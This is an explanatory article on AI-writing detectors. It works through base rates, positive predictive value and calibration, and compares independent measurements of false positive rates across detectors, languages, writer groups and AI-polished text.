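# Base rates and false accusations when detectors look for rare synthetic content

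## What a detector reports and what a flag means

An AI detector is a program that examines a text, image, recording or video for signs that an AI model produced it. Synthetic content is content that an AI model produced wholly or mainly. Schools run detectors on coursework, and editors run them on submissions. Detectors miss some synthetic items and flag some genuine ones. On test collections, they often wrongly flag at most one in a hundred genuine items. But a detector that examines many genuine items and very few synthetic ones can still produce more wrong flags than right ones. Statisticians call this the base rate problem. It also arises in screening for rare diseases, where most positive results can come from healthy patients even when the test is good.

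In late 2026, the American broadcaster NPR reported on editors who screen submissions with detectors, and on writers who say they were falsely accused of using AI and wonder what triggered the flag (Johnston, 2026, *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?*).

### What "98%" could mean

Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, imagines an instructor who pastes a biology undergraduate's homework essay into a detector and reads "98% AI-generated". The number might be the probability that an AI model wrote the essay, the fraction of the essay that looks machine-written, or an internal score that the developers rescaled to resemble a percentage and that can't be read directly as either. Companies that sell detectors differ in which of these they report, so to interpret the number, the instructor has to know which product produced it.

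A score of "100% AI" from GPTZero, a popular commercial detector, means that the model is confident that AI wrote the whole document, not that AI wrote 100% of the sentences, as the company explained in October 2026. GPTZero's *How to Understand Your AI Scan Results* gives the example of an article that a person wrote and ChatGPT polished. The detector returned 4% AI, 57% mixed and 39% human. These are its probabilities for three possible labels, not the shares of sentences from each source. *Human-Written Content Flagged as AI*, from the detector company Originality.ai, likewise describes a score of 90% as a "confidence signal" about the text.

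Turnitin, whose software many universities use to check coursework for plagiarism, reports the percentage of "qualifying text" that its model identifies as likely AI-generated. Qualifying text means prose sentences in longer pieces of writing, according to Turnitin's *Using the AI Writing Report*. Turnitin replaces scores from 1% to 19% with an asterisk because its own testing found more false positives in that range. The detector company Pangram also describes its score as a share of the text. Its *What does your AI detection score mean?* (2026) explains that a 30% score on a ten-page paper likely means that about three pages show the patterns of a language model.

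So from GPTZero, the instructor's 98% means near-certainty about the essay as a whole, while from Turnitin it means that nearly all of the sentences look synthetic. Confusing the two might not matter much at 98%, but it does in the middle of the scale. Adam notes in *How the Best AI Detector Provides Interpretable Scores*, a post on GPTZero's site, that 50% could mean either that the detector is evenly split about the whole document or that it has found half of the text to be AI-generated. Turnitin's *AI writing FAQs UK* (2023) uses both kinds of percentage in a single sentence, stating that when the company reports 40% of a text as AI-generated, it is 98% confident that this is the case.

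Rescaled scores are even harder to interpret. *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026) describes an output between 0 and 1, "normalized" for easier interpretation. Scores up to 0.25 mean human, scores of 0.75 and above mean AI, and the range between is divided into two grades of AI assistance. Nothing in that scheme makes a score of 0.75 a 75% chance that the text is AI-generated. The successor, Pangram 4, adds a confidence label of high, medium or low. According to the company, as quoted in eesel AI's *Pangram 4*, the label reflects how sharply the model's internal distribution peaks and "is not a calibrated probability estimate".

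A detector's score can be read as a probability only if it is calibrated. Under the standard definition, which Adam gives, a calibrated detector is correct for 79% of the documents that score about 79%. GPTZero adjusts its scores to come close to this. But a detector is calibrated on a particular collection of documents, with its own mix of human and synthetic text. Schnell points out that scores calibrated on equal numbers of each may be wrong in a classroom where AI-written essays are much rarer or much more common.

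Suppose a company tests its detector on a collection that is half synthetic and half human, and 98 of every 100 documents that score 98% are synthetic. The score is perfectly calibrated for that collection, and synthetic documents receive it 49 times as often as human ones. Suppose the rates are 49 in 1,000 for synthetic documents and 1 in 1,000 for human ones. If the same rates hold at a university where 100 of 10,000 essays are synthetic, about 5 of the synthetic essays will score 98%, and so will about 10 of the 9,900 human essays. An essay with that score then has about a one-in-three chance of being synthetic.

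For *AI Detectors Falsely Accuse Students of Cheating*, published in Bloomberg Businessweek, Davalos and Yin (2024) ran GPTZero and Copyleaks on 500 application essays that Texas A&M University received in the summer of 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT. The detectors flagged 1% to 2% of the essays, in some cases with near 100% certainty. When the base rate is zero, as it was here, the probability that a flagged essay is synthetic is also zero, whatever certainty the detector reports.

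### From a score to a flag

A detector gives each item a score. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a Becker Friedman Institute brief on an audit of four detectors, describes this score as a number that rises with the likelihood that the text is AI-generated. Most decisions need a yes or a no, so someone picks a threshold, and every item that scores above it receives a flag.

Developers describe a detector's flags with two rates, which they measure on items whose origin they know. Sensitivity, also called recall or the true positive rate, is the share of synthetic items that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of genuine items that it flags. Bruff explains in *The paradox of the false positive* that Turnitin's advertised false positive rate of 1% means the tool will flag, on average, one of every 100 samples of actual student writing.

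Loosening the rule for a flag catches more AI text but also flags more human text. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran GPTZero on nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's program in public policy, each with five essays, from 2020 to 2025. When they counted only essays that GPTZero labelled "AI written" with high confidence, it flagged 0.1% of the essays from 2020, which applicants wrote before ChatGPT existed, and 29.4% of those from 2025. When they also counted essays labelled "mixed" and accepted any level of confidence, the figures rose to 1.4% and 53.7%. The looser rule caught much more AI use in 2025, but it also flagged about fourteen times as many of the 2020 essays.

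Better engineering can improve this trade, but only up to a limit, which Schnell states exactly. Let P_H(x) be the probability that a human writer produces the text x, and P_A(x) the probability that an AI model does. An ideal detector that knew both distributions would assign each text to the likelier source, and it would still be wrong whenever the text had in fact come from the less likely one. If half of all texts are synthetic, its average error is

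½ × Σ min{P_H(x), P_A(x)} = ½ × (1 − TV),

where the sum runs over all possible texts, and TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two distributions lie, from 0 when they are identical to 1 when no text could come from both. Unless TV equals 1, some error remains. The threshold only decides how much of it falls on innocent writers and how much consists of synthetic text that gets through. A longer text can contain more evidence and so push the distributions apart, which is one reason that Turnitin will not score fewer than 300 words.

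Sensitivity and the false positive rate describe how the detector behaves when an item's origin is known. The instructor has a flag but does not know the item's origin, and so needs two more quantities. The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of items in a given population that are synthetic. The positive predictive value, which some papers call precision, is the share of flagged items that are synthetic.

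A base rate belongs to a particular population and unit of counting. In the 2025 admissions cycle, Isley and colleagues found that 29.4% of the essays met their strict definition, but 56.1% of the applicants had submitted at least one such essay. Either number would be a reasonable answer to the question "how common is AI writing among our applicants?"

### Counting the flags

Schnell connects these quantities with an example of 10,000 essays, 1% of which are AI-generated. The imaginary detector has a sensitivity of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%, so it flags 95 of the 100 AI-generated essays and 495 of the 9,900 human ones. Only 95 of the 590 flags, about 16%, are correct, and about five in six flagged essays were written by humans.

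If half of the essays were AI-generated, the same detector would flag 4,750 of the 5,000 synthetic essays and 250 of the 5,000 human ones, and 95% of its flags would be correct.

The general formula comes from the same count with letters in place of numbers. Write π for the base rate, s for sensitivity and f for the false positive rate. Among N items, πN are synthetic, and the detector flags πsN of them. The other (1 − π)N are genuine, and the detector flags (1 − π)fN of those. The positive predictive value is the first number of flags divided by the sum of both. N cancels, which leaves

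PPV = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f).

This is Bayes' theorem applied to a flag. s is Pr(flag | synthetic), the chance of a flag given that the item is synthetic, while the positive predictive value is Pr(synthetic | flag). The two look alike and people often confuse them, but s can be 95% when the positive predictive value is only 16%. The positive predictive value also depends on the base rate, and testing the detector on labelled examples will not reveal the base rate in a particular classroom.

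When Turnitin launched its detector in 2023, its chief product officer, Annie Chechitelli, said in EdWeek Market Brief's *Turnitin Latest Company to Debut AI-Writing Detection Tool* that to keep the false positive rate below 1%, the company flags something only when it is "98 percent sure", based on data from its own laboratory. The 1% is the share of human-written papers that are flagged, whereas the 98% is the share of flagged papers that are synthetic and can hold only for the laboratory's mix of papers. If 1% of papers were synthetic, a detector that caught all of them and had a 1% false positive rate would be right in only about half of its flags. In 10,000 papers, it would flag 100 correctly and 99 wrongly.

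One can also run the formula backwards, from the reliability that a university wants to the false positive rate that it needs. Solving for f gives

f = πs(1 − PPV) / ((1 − π) × PPV).

For 95% of flags to be right at the 1% base rate, the detector would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 2,000, a hundredth of its original 5%. It finds 95 of the 100 synthetic essays, so it could wrongly flag only 5 of the 9,900 human essays. For 99% of flags to be right, it would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 10,000.

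Improving sensitivity hardly helps. If the detector caught all 100 synthetic essays and kept its 5% false positive rate, the positive predictive value would rise from 16% to 17%. When synthetic items are rare, better sensitivity can add only a few correct flags, while the wrong flags come from the much larger number of genuine items. As a rough check, if the false positive rate is about as large as the base rate, about half of the flags are wrong, even with excellent sensitivity.

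There is now good evidence of false positive rates below 1 in 2,000, a rate that would have seemed fanciful in 2023. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), a study of web crawls, tested Pangram 4 on 20,100 pages from a control period that should contain almost no machine-written text. The detector flagged 2 of them, or about 1 in 10,000. The company's own figure is 1 in 24,000, according to The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake*. At 1 in 10,000, Schnell's example of 10,000 essays with a 1% base rate would yield about one wrong flag alongside the 95 correct ones.

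However, two errors are too few to estimate a rate reliably, and a true rate of 1 in 5,000 could easily have produced them. The rate also depends a good deal on the kind of writing, and web pages differ from student essays. For the earlier Pangram 3.3, Masrour and colleagues give a false positive rate of 0.02% on English academic writing and 0.49% on poetry. The academic rate comfortably meets the 1-in-2,000 requirement, but the poetry rate is about ten times too high. At a 1% base rate, roughly a third of flagged poems would have been written by humans.

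### Four things called the false accusation rate

A flag becomes an accusation only when someone acts on it, but people informally use a detector's "false accusation rate" to mean any of four quantities.

- **An innocent person's risk per test.** This is the false positive rate, f. The denominator is all human work.
- **The share of flags that are wrong.** This is 1 − PPV, and statisticians call it the false discovery rate. The denominator is all flagged work.
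- **The number of innocent people flagged.** If each of N people submits one item, this is N(1 − π)f. It is a count, and it grows with the size of the institution.
- **An innocent person's risk of at least one flag over many tests.** For k tests with independent errors, this is 1 − (1 − f)^k.

A student who writes essays without help cares about the risk of being flagged each time an essay is checked, and the risk of being flagged at least once over a whole degree. A hearing board with a flagged essay in front of it needs to know what share of flags are wrong. An administrator who has to find staff for the appeals needs to know how many flags are wrong.

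The table shows how each changes as the base rate rises. The figures are for the detector in Schnell's example (95% sensitivity, 5% false positive rate) and 10,000 writers who submit one essay each, except in the last column, which is for an innocent writer who submits 40 essays in total.

| Base rate | Right flags | Innocent writers flagged | Share of flags that are wrong | Innocent writer's risk per essay | Innocent writer's risk over 40 essays |
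|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 495 | 84% | 5% | 87% |
| 10% | 950 | 450 | 32% | 5% | 87% |
| 50% | 4,750 | 250 | 5% | 5% | 87% |

As AI writing spreads, the share of flags that are wrong falls from 84% to 5%. The number of innocent writers flagged falls only by half, and only because there are fewer of them to flag. The two risks that an innocent writer faces do not change. These results assume that human writing keeps looking the same as AI writing spreads, which may not be true.

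When synthetic essays become common, a flag becomes better evidence for the board, but an honest student's essay is just as likely to be flagged as before. People who argue that detectors are no longer dangerous because AI writing is everywhere can be right about the share of flags that are wrong, and an honest student who disagrees can still be right about the risk per essay.

The bottom row also helps explain why people confuse these quantities. At a 50% base rate, with equal error rates in both directions, the share of flags that are wrong and the false positive rate are both 5%. Developers often test on roughly balanced collections, where the difference is easy to miss. Even careful documentation can give both quantities without explaining how they differ. On one support page, GPTZero gives an "error rate" of less than 2% for highly confident results, which reads as the share of those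 verdicts that are wrong. A few lines later it gives a "false positive ratio" of 1%, which in the usual sense is the share of human texts that are wrongly flagged. The first figure depends on the mix of texts GPTZero used to measure it.

### Many tests on one person

If a detector has a false positive rate of 1%, a student who honestly writes 40 essays during a degree has about a 33% chance (1 − 0.99^40) of being wrongly flagged at least once. At a rate of 1 in 2,000, the chance would be about 2%. A student can reach 40 submissions within a semester. Moira Olmsted, a student at Central Methodist University in Missouri whose case Davalos and Yin describe, had to write three reading summaries a week for one course.

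The 33% figure depends on errors being independent, meaning that a wrong flag on one essay doesn't make a wrong flag on the next more likely. If the detector instead flagged every essay from 1% of honest students because of their style, and none from the rest, each student in that 1% would receive 40 wrong flags. The average would still be 0.4 wrong flags per honest student, but a few students would receive all of them.

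Every applicant in the admissions data submitted five essays, so we can check whether false flags cluster on the same people. With the loosest GPTZero rule, Isley and colleagues found that the detector flagged 1.4% of the 2020 essays and at least one essay from 6.4% of the applicants. If errors were independent, the share of applicants would be 1 − 0.986^5, or about 6.8%, compared with 1.4% if all the false flags had fallen on the same people. The other two cycles before ChatGPT look similar, with 4.7% of applicants flagged against an expected 4.9% in 2021, and 6.8% against 7.7% in 2022. The observed share is slightly below the prediction in each cycle, which would happen if errors clustered a little, but the gaps are within sampling error.

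So independence is a fair approximation for these applicants, even though the same person wrote all five essays in each application. But there could still be a small group with a much higher risk. If 1 applicant in 500 had all five essays flagged and the remaining errors fell at random, about 6.1% of applicants would have had at least one flag, and the 2020 data are not enough to distinguish that from 6.4%. The average false positive rate would understate the risk for members of such a group.

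Adam gives the common advice not to punish anyone based on a single scan, and suggests building up a history of results as stronger evidence. A history does add evidence when errors are independent. But when the errors are tied to the writer, the fifth flag on an innocent student comes from the same habits of style as the first and adds very little. Olmsted has autism and told the university that she writes in a formulaic way. Her professor told her that the detector had flagged her work before. The university eventually changed her grade, but warned her that it would treat another flag like plagiarism.

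### Vanderbilt's 750 papers

Vanderbilt University's *Guidance on AI Detection and Why We're Disabling Turnitin's AI Detector* (2023) announced in August that the university was turning off the detector, which Turnitin had switched on that April with less than 24 hours' notice to customers. The reasons included a calculation that produced the best-known number in this debate. Vanderbilt had submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin in 2022, and Turnitin claimed a false positive rate of 1%, so if the tool had existed then, "around 750 student papers could have been incorrectly labeled" as partly AI-written.

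The calculation, 75,000 × 0.01, is N(1 − π)f with π set to zero, so it treats every paper as human-written. This is nearly true for 2022, because OpenAI released ChatGPT only on 30 November of that year. For any later year, the calculation gives an upper limit on the number of wrong flags, assuming Turnitin's 1% is correct. If 10% of the papers had been synthetic, there would have been 675 wrong flags.

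We can't tell from the 750 what share of flags are wrong, because Vanderbilt didn't estimate the total number of flags. In 2022, when there were almost no synthetic papers to find, nearly every flag would have been a mistake. Campus Technology's *Turnitin AI Detection Rates* (2023) reported that by the following summer Turnitin had checked 65 million papers and found at least 20% AI writing in 10.3% of them. Turnitin had specified in May that its false positive rate of less than 1% applied to documents above the same 20% mark, so the two figures can be combined. If the detector flags 10.3% of all papers, and wrong flags make up at most 1% of all papers, then fewer than one flag in ten is wrong. At Vanderbilt's volume, that would be about 7,700 flags, with at most 750 of them wrong.

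Calculating this limit, f divided by the share of all items that the detector flags, doesn't require the base rate, but it does require a reliable value of f. If Turnitin's real false positive rate had been 3%, the limit would have risen to nearly three flags in ten. Outsiders could not check the rate because Turnitin declined to let Davalos and Yin test its service.

Vanderbilt carefully wrote that 750 papers "could have been" wrongly flagged. GradPilot's *Turnitin Fails* (2025), a marketing page for a rival essay checker, turned this estimate into "the 750 Students It Wrongly Flagged". The detector never ran on the 2022 papers, so it flagged none of these students. The estimated 750 papers also need not come from 750 people, because one student may submit a dozen papers in a year.

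Washington State University repeated the calculation when it cancelled its own Turnitin detector in February 2026. According to Token Runner's *Detectors Out* (2026), the university counted nearly 150,000 assignments in one term, applied the 1% rate and estimated almost 1,500 wrong flags. This estimate assumes that people wrote all of the assignments, which was nearly true in 2022 but is hard to believe of a recent term, so 1,500 is an upper limit. If a third of the assignments were synthetic, the figure would be about 1,000.

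The provost's office at Washington State University told instructors in *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection Software* (2026) that 33% of hearing cases over AI use between 2023 and 2025 ended in a finding of "not responsible", because the accuser had offered no evidence beyond the detector's result. This figure covers only the flags that an instructor pursued to a hearing, and the boards were ruling on whether the evidence was enough, so some of the students found not responsible may have used AI. The figure therefore doesn't measure the share of flags that are wrong.

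## Measuring how often human work is flagged

Vanderbilt and Washington State had to rely on Turnitin's own figure of 1% for its false positive rate. Outsiders have measured the rate for several other detectors by running them on texts known to be written by people and counting the flags. The best commercial products wrongly flag at most about 1% of ordinary English prose. The rate can be many times higher for free detectors, for languages absent from a detector's training data, and for text that a person wrote and an AI model then polished.

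### The lowest possible error

When half of all texts are synthetic, no detector can have an average error below ½(1 − TV). The total variation distance, TV, also limits the two rates that developers report. It is the largest gap that any detector can achieve between its sensitivity s and its false positive rate f:

s − f ≤ TV.

A detector can be treated as a list of all the texts it would flag. Its sensitivity is the chance that an AI model produces a text on the list, and its false positive rate is the chance that a person does. The difference between these two rates is largest when the list contains exactly the texts that an AI model is more likely to produce than a person is, and this largest difference is the total variation distance (TV) between AI and human text.

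If the total variation distance (TV) between human and synthetic text is 0.9, a detector that catches 95% of synthetic texts must flag at least 5% of human ones. A detector that never flags a human text must miss at least 10% of synthetic texts. A false positive rate therefore means little without the detector's sensitivity, since a program that never flags anything has a false positive rate of zero.

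Longer texts usually help, because they contain more evidence. Suppose a stylistic feature appears in 60% of AI-written sentences and 40% of human ones. A detector that judges a single sentence by this feature alone will be wrong 40% of the time. If it judges a text by the majority of 101 sentences, it will be wrong only about 2% of the time, provided the sentences vary independently. But Schnell points out that this improvement isn't guaranteed. Extra text can't make an ideal detector worse, but it won't make it better if every new sentence only repeats the evidence of the first.

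The formula also treats human writing as a single source. Schnell objects that a schoolchild in an exam, a novelist on the fifteenth draft and a scientist writing in a second language don't draw from the same distribution. Each kind of writing overlaps with AI text to a different degree, so each has its own limit. A detector that does well on one kind may do badly on another.

### Testing on writing from before ChatGPT

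To measure a false positive rate, researchers need control text, meaning writing they know to be human. Most use texts written before ChatGPT's release and count every flag as an error.

For the Becker Friedman Institute audit, Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020: 1,000 excerpts from novels, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. They tested three commercial detectors (Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai) and a free one built on RoBERTa, an older language model. With the threshold at 0.5, Pangram flagged none of the passages, Originality.ai flagged 0.11%, GPTZero 0.71% and the free detector 95%.

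Originality.ai flagged human work at a low rate, but at the same threshold it missed between 16% and 37% of the passages from three of the four AI models in the test. Pangram and GPTZero missed less than 3% from any model.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, tested the versions of the same three products available in June 2026. Its control text was 495 passages of about 500 words each, all published before 2022, by 99 well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them. Originality.ai flagged 19, and 16 of those were fiction, or about one in ten of the fiction passages.

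The earlier audit found that Originality.ai flagged only 0.25% of novel excerpts, even at a very low threshold. The company may have changed its model between the two tests. The older test may also have been too easy, because its novels came from Project Gutenberg, a free online library that developers could well have used for training.

A general weakness of public control text is that detectors may have been trained on it. In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) used reviews of scientific papers from 2017 or earlier. Pangram flagged none of the human reviews and GPTZero flagged 1%, but the researchers warn that both companies may have trained on the same public dataset. They think this is unlikely to explain Pangram's zero, because the company reports a rate of about 1 in 10,000 elsewhere, though that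 figure isn't an independent check.

The admissions essays that Isley and colleagues studied avoid most of this problem. Applicants sent them privately to one university, so developers are unlikely to have trained on them. The essays also resemble the writing that institutions want to screen. Under the strict rule, GPTZero flagged 0.1% of the essays from 2020 and 2021 and 0.3% of those from 2022. Pangram labeled 0.1% or fewer of each year's essays "AI".

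The table shows the share of human texts that each product flagged as AI.

| Control text | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,992 passages in six genres (Becker Friedman Institute, threshold 0.5) | 0% | 0.71% | 0.11% |
| 495 passages by 99 authors (Epoch AI, default verdicts) | 0% | 0% | 3.8% |
| Admissions essays, 2020–2022 (Isley and colleagues, strict rule) | 0.0–0.1% | 0.1–0.3% | not tested |

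Isley and colleagues removed headers, essay prompts and leftover formatting marks from the essays before running the detectors. Across all six years, this cleaning changed the label of 1,015 essays (2.7%), 865 of them from AI to non-AI. An admissions office that uploaded the raw files might therefore see more flags than the researchers did.

### What zero errors can prove

If a detector wrongly flags a fraction f of human texts, the chance that it flags none of n independent human texts is (1 − f)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for f gives the 95% upper bound, which is about 3/n. This is the highest false positive rate that remains reasonably plausible after a test with no false positives.

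The upper bound on the false positive rate is about 0.6%, or 1 in 165, for Epoch AI's 495 passages and 0.15% for the 1,992 passages on which Pangram made no errors. To support a claim that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, a tester would need about 30,000 human texts with no flags. The study of web crawls comes closest to this size. It had two flags on 20,100 control pages, which gives an upper bound of about 1 in 3,200.

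In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human texts before using Pangram to check web pages that AI search engines cite. Neither detector flagged any of the human texts, which the researchers describe as relatively consistent with the companies' reported error rate of roughly 1 in 10,000. However, a detector that wrongly flagged 1 human text in 100 would also have a 13% chance of flagging none of the 200. The upper bound on the error rate from this test is 1.5%, which is 150 times the rate the companies report.

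These bounds assume that errors are independent. Epoch AI took five passages from each of 99 authors. If a detector that misjudges one passage by an author tends to misjudge the other four, the 495 passages provide less information than passages from 495 different authors would. In the extreme case, where all five passages always get the same result, there are effectively only 99 observations, and the upper bound rises to 3%.

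Small tests can still reveal differences. If GPTZero's false positive rate on Epoch AI's passages had been 0.71%, the rate in the earlier audit, it would have had only about a 3% chance of flagging none of the 495, as it did. So either GPTZero improved between the two tests or Epoch AI's passages were easier to classify.

### Non-native writers

The best-known evidence that detectors are unfair comes from *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023). Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays that Chinese students had written for TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors flagged 61.3% of the TOEFL essays and 5.1% of the American ones. All seven flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays, and only two of the 91 were not flagged by any.

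Liang and colleagues traced much of the gap to perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. AI-written text tends to have low perplexity, and several early detectors relied on this. But people who write with a limited vocabulary also produce predictable text. When the researchers used ChatGPT to enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the average false positive rate fell to 11.6%.

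These numbers come from 2023 detectors and two small groups of writers who differed in age and task as well as native language. Isley and colleagues made a closer comparison, between applicants to the same program who answered the same prompts. They found no evidence of a higher false positive rate for international applicants, or for those who submitted scores from TOEFL or IELTS, a similar test.

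Under the strict rule, fewer than 1% of applicants before ChatGPT received any false flag, so this comparison depends on a few dozen people at most. It could easily miss a moderate difference between the groups, but it is enough to rule out anything like the 2023 gap, at least for this detector and these applicants.

Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, tested the perplexity explanation in Czech and found the opposite of the expected pattern, with essays by non-native speakers less predictable to a language model than essays by native schoolchildren. A limited vocabulary makes text more predictable, but grammatical mistakes make it less so, and in Czech, which has complex word forms, the mistakes had the larger effect. The researchers also tested three kinds of detector, including a commercial one, and found no systematic bias against non-native writers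 in any of them.

In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 free detectors on 135,389 documents by non-native English speakers, obtained from an editing company, before and after a native speaker edited each one. This let them compare two versions of the same document rather than the work of different people. On documents from before ChatGPT, editing lowered MAGE's false positive rate from 16.7% to 7.6% but raised Fast-DetectGPT's from 25.2% to 31.6%. If detectors simply penalised non-native English, editing should have lowered both rates.

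The choice of detector mattered far more than the editing. On the same unedited documents, Binoculars flagged 0.0% and Log-rank flagged 100%. Log-rank looks at how highly a language model ranks each word among the possible next words. A detector that flags every document has its threshold in the wrong place for that kind of writing, and its flags carry no information. Park and colleagues didn't test the main commercial products.

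### Autistic writers

Moira Olmsted's case may or may not be typical of autistic writers. In *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, Chambers and Kelley (2026) looked for a wider pattern in about 60,000 Reddit posts from 13 forums for autistic people and 12 general forums. They scored the posts with a detector that OpenAI released in 2019 to recognise text from GPT-2, a forerunner of ChatGPT. It flagged 1.9% of the posts from the autism forums and 1.5% of the others.

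The posts from the autism forums were shorter on average, and the detector flagged short posts more often. But the gap remained when Chambers and Kelley kept only posts of more than 300 words and cut each one to exactly 300. The detector then flagged 1.7% of the posts from the autism forums and 1.2% of the others, a difference of about five per 1,000 posts. Perplexity can't explain the difference, because the posts from the autism forums were, if anything, slightly less predictable.

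This is weak evidence about any detector a school would use today. The detector tested is obsolete, and posting in a forum is only a rough sign of whether someone is autistic. Some of the posts also date from after the release of ChatGPT, so a few of the flags may have been right. The result is still a reason to run the same test on current products, because a risk about 40% higher for one group would not show up in an average rate.

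### Kazakh

Turnitin, GPTZero, Copyleaks, Originality.ai and Pangram do not list Kazakh among their supported languages, so a school in Kazakhstan might download a free detector trained on English. In *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, Ozaman (2026) ran five such detectors on 1,530 Kazakh passages from before ChatGPT. At their default thresholds, the detectors flagged 0%, 11.8%, 25.5%, 59.3% and 81.4% of the passages.

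The detector with the perfect score also caught none of the AI-written passages. The detector that flagged 81.4% of human passages flagged a smaller share of the AI-written ones, so a flag from it was weak evidence that a person had written the text. When Ozaman reset the thresholds so that each detector flagged only 1% of a sample of human Kazakh, none caught more than 1.3% of AI-written passages, about what random flagging would achieve.

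Control text in smaller languages can be poor. Ozaman, a native speaker, checked a random sample of 52 human passages and judged only 33 to be sound. Most of the others were cut off or garbled, or read like machine translations. But the worst detector also flagged 28 of the 33 sound passages, so bad control text does not explain its errors.

### Length, genre and the threshold

The Becker Friedman Institute audit found higher error rates on very short texts. Among human passages under 50 words, GPTZero and Pangram both had their highest rates on restaurant reviews, flagging 3.3% and 2.5% respectively. The researchers had only about 160 passages this short, so these rates come from only a few errors.

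Ozaman found that a detector's training data can make it flag short human texts more often. A detector he trained on Kazakh flagged 7.6% of full-length human passages at the default threshold of 0.5, but 24.4% of human passages cut to their first 50 words. In the training data, 18.5% of the AI-written examples but only 0.5% of the human ones had fewer than 120 words, so the detector had partly learned to classify short texts as AI-written. A detector with different training showed the reverse, flagging 81.4% of full-length human passages but only 14.2% of the short ones.

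Genre can matter more than whether the writer is a native speaker. Al Ali and colleagues trained a simple classifier on Czech news, fiction and non-fiction. It flagged 1.0% of new human texts in those genres, but 80.2% of thesis abstracts from 2020 and 2021. It also flagged 8.7% of essays by non-native speakers and 6.2% of those by native schoolchildren, a difference that could be due to chance.

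Differences between academic subjects are harder to interpret. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) found that Pangram flagged 2.1% of chemistry abstracts and 26.6% of theology abstracts from 2023 to 2025. They rightly avoid calling these false positives, since some of the abstracts may have been written with AI. Pangram flagged none of the 74 theology abstracts from 2013 to 2015, before AI writing tools were in common use, which puts the upper bound on its false positive rate for theology at about 4%. Most of the recent theology flags therefore probably reflect some AI use, unless the way theologians write without AI has changed.

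The threshold determines how much of this variation leads to flags. Ozaman's own detector ranked human and AI-written passages almost perfectly, so its 7.6% false positive rate came from a badly placed threshold. When he set the threshold on full-length Kazakh control text, the detector flagged 1.0% of the 50-word passages, down from 24.4%. But he had only 391 human passages for this, and he estimates that a threshold set to a 1% false positive rate on a sample that small can have a true rate anywhere from 0.4% to 2.6%. An institution that fixes a maximum false positive rate in advance (a policy cap) faces the same uncertainty.

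Raising the threshold doesn't always reduce the number of human passages flagged. In the audit of everyday English, GPTZero flagged 0.71% of human passages at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, which suggests that it scored those passages above 0.9.

The false positive rate of OpenAI's 2019 detector varied widely across four of these studies. Versions of it flagged about 1.7% of the Reddit posts, 11.8% of the Kazakh passages, 93% of the unedited manuscripts and 95% of the everyday English passages. Reddit posts and blog posts don't differ enough to explain a gap that large, so the researchers may also have used different versions or read the scores differently. Anyone who quotes a false positive rate for a free detector should therefore give the version, the threshold and the kind of text.

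### When an AI model polishes human writing

The control texts so far were all written by people without AI help. Many people now write a draft and ask an AI model to improve the wording. Whether a flag on the result is an error depends on what the rules allow.

Some scientific conferences ban reviewers from using AI, while others allow it for grammar and phrasing but not for content. Saha and colleagues tested whether detectors could enforce either rule. They gave old human-written reviews to five AI models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and told them to improve the grammar, flow and clarity while preserving the meaning. They discarded any result more than 25% longer than the original. Pangram and GPTZero then labelled each polished review "AI", "mixed" or "human".

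Pangram labelled 3.1% of the polished reviews "AI" and 74.7% "human", which leaves about 22% "mixed". GPTZero labelled 3.4% "AI" and 10.5% "human", which leaves about 86% "mixed". The table shows what these labels would mean under the two rules.

| Rule | Labels that count as a flag | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polishing allowed | "AI" only | 3.1% wrongly flagged | 3.4% wrongly flagged |
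| Polishing allowed | "AI" or "mixed" | 25.3% wrongly flagged | 89.5% wrongly flagged |
| All AI use forbidden | "AI" or "mixed" | 25.3% rightly flagged | 89.5% rightly flagged |

The last two rows contain the same numbers, but GPTZero's 89.5% is a very high false positive rate under one rule and a good sensitivity under the other. Saha and colleagues conclude that conferences can't currently enforce a rule that allows only polishing. Even when only the "AI" label counts, they consider a 3% error rate far too high for accusations of misconduct. They calculate that this rate would produce 2,250 wrongful accusations at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference with over 75,000 reviews. But the 3% applies only to AI-polished reviews, so the total would be that high only if reviewers had polished every review with AI.

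The rate also depends on which AI model did the polishing and what instructions it received. Pangram labelled 0.5% of the reviews polished by GPT-5 as "AI", compared with 5.5% for Qwen-3-30B, a smaller Chinese model. When the researchers left out the request to preserve content, or attached the scientific paper under review, the models tended to add points of their own, and Pangram labelled around 20% of the resulting reviews "AI". Grammarly-style grammar corrections did not cause a comparable problem.

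Karr and colleagues report much higher rates for abstracts refined with AI. They asked Gemini 3 Flash to refine 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015, none of which Pangram or GPTZero had flagged. Pangram flagged 64.4% of the refined versions and GPTZero flagged 37.6%. Karr and colleagues describe the refinement as light editing, and see the flags as a risk to students who write their own work and use AI only to improve the language.

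However, their prompt asked the model to improve the prose and make it sound more human, not just to correct the grammar. They also counted every score of 0.5 or more as a flag. On Pangram's published scale for its next version, scores from 0.25 to 0.75 indicate AI assistance rather than AI authorship, so Saha and colleagues might have recorded some of these flags as "mixed". The differences in the amount of rewriting and in the definition of a flag could each explain much of the gap between 3% and 64%.

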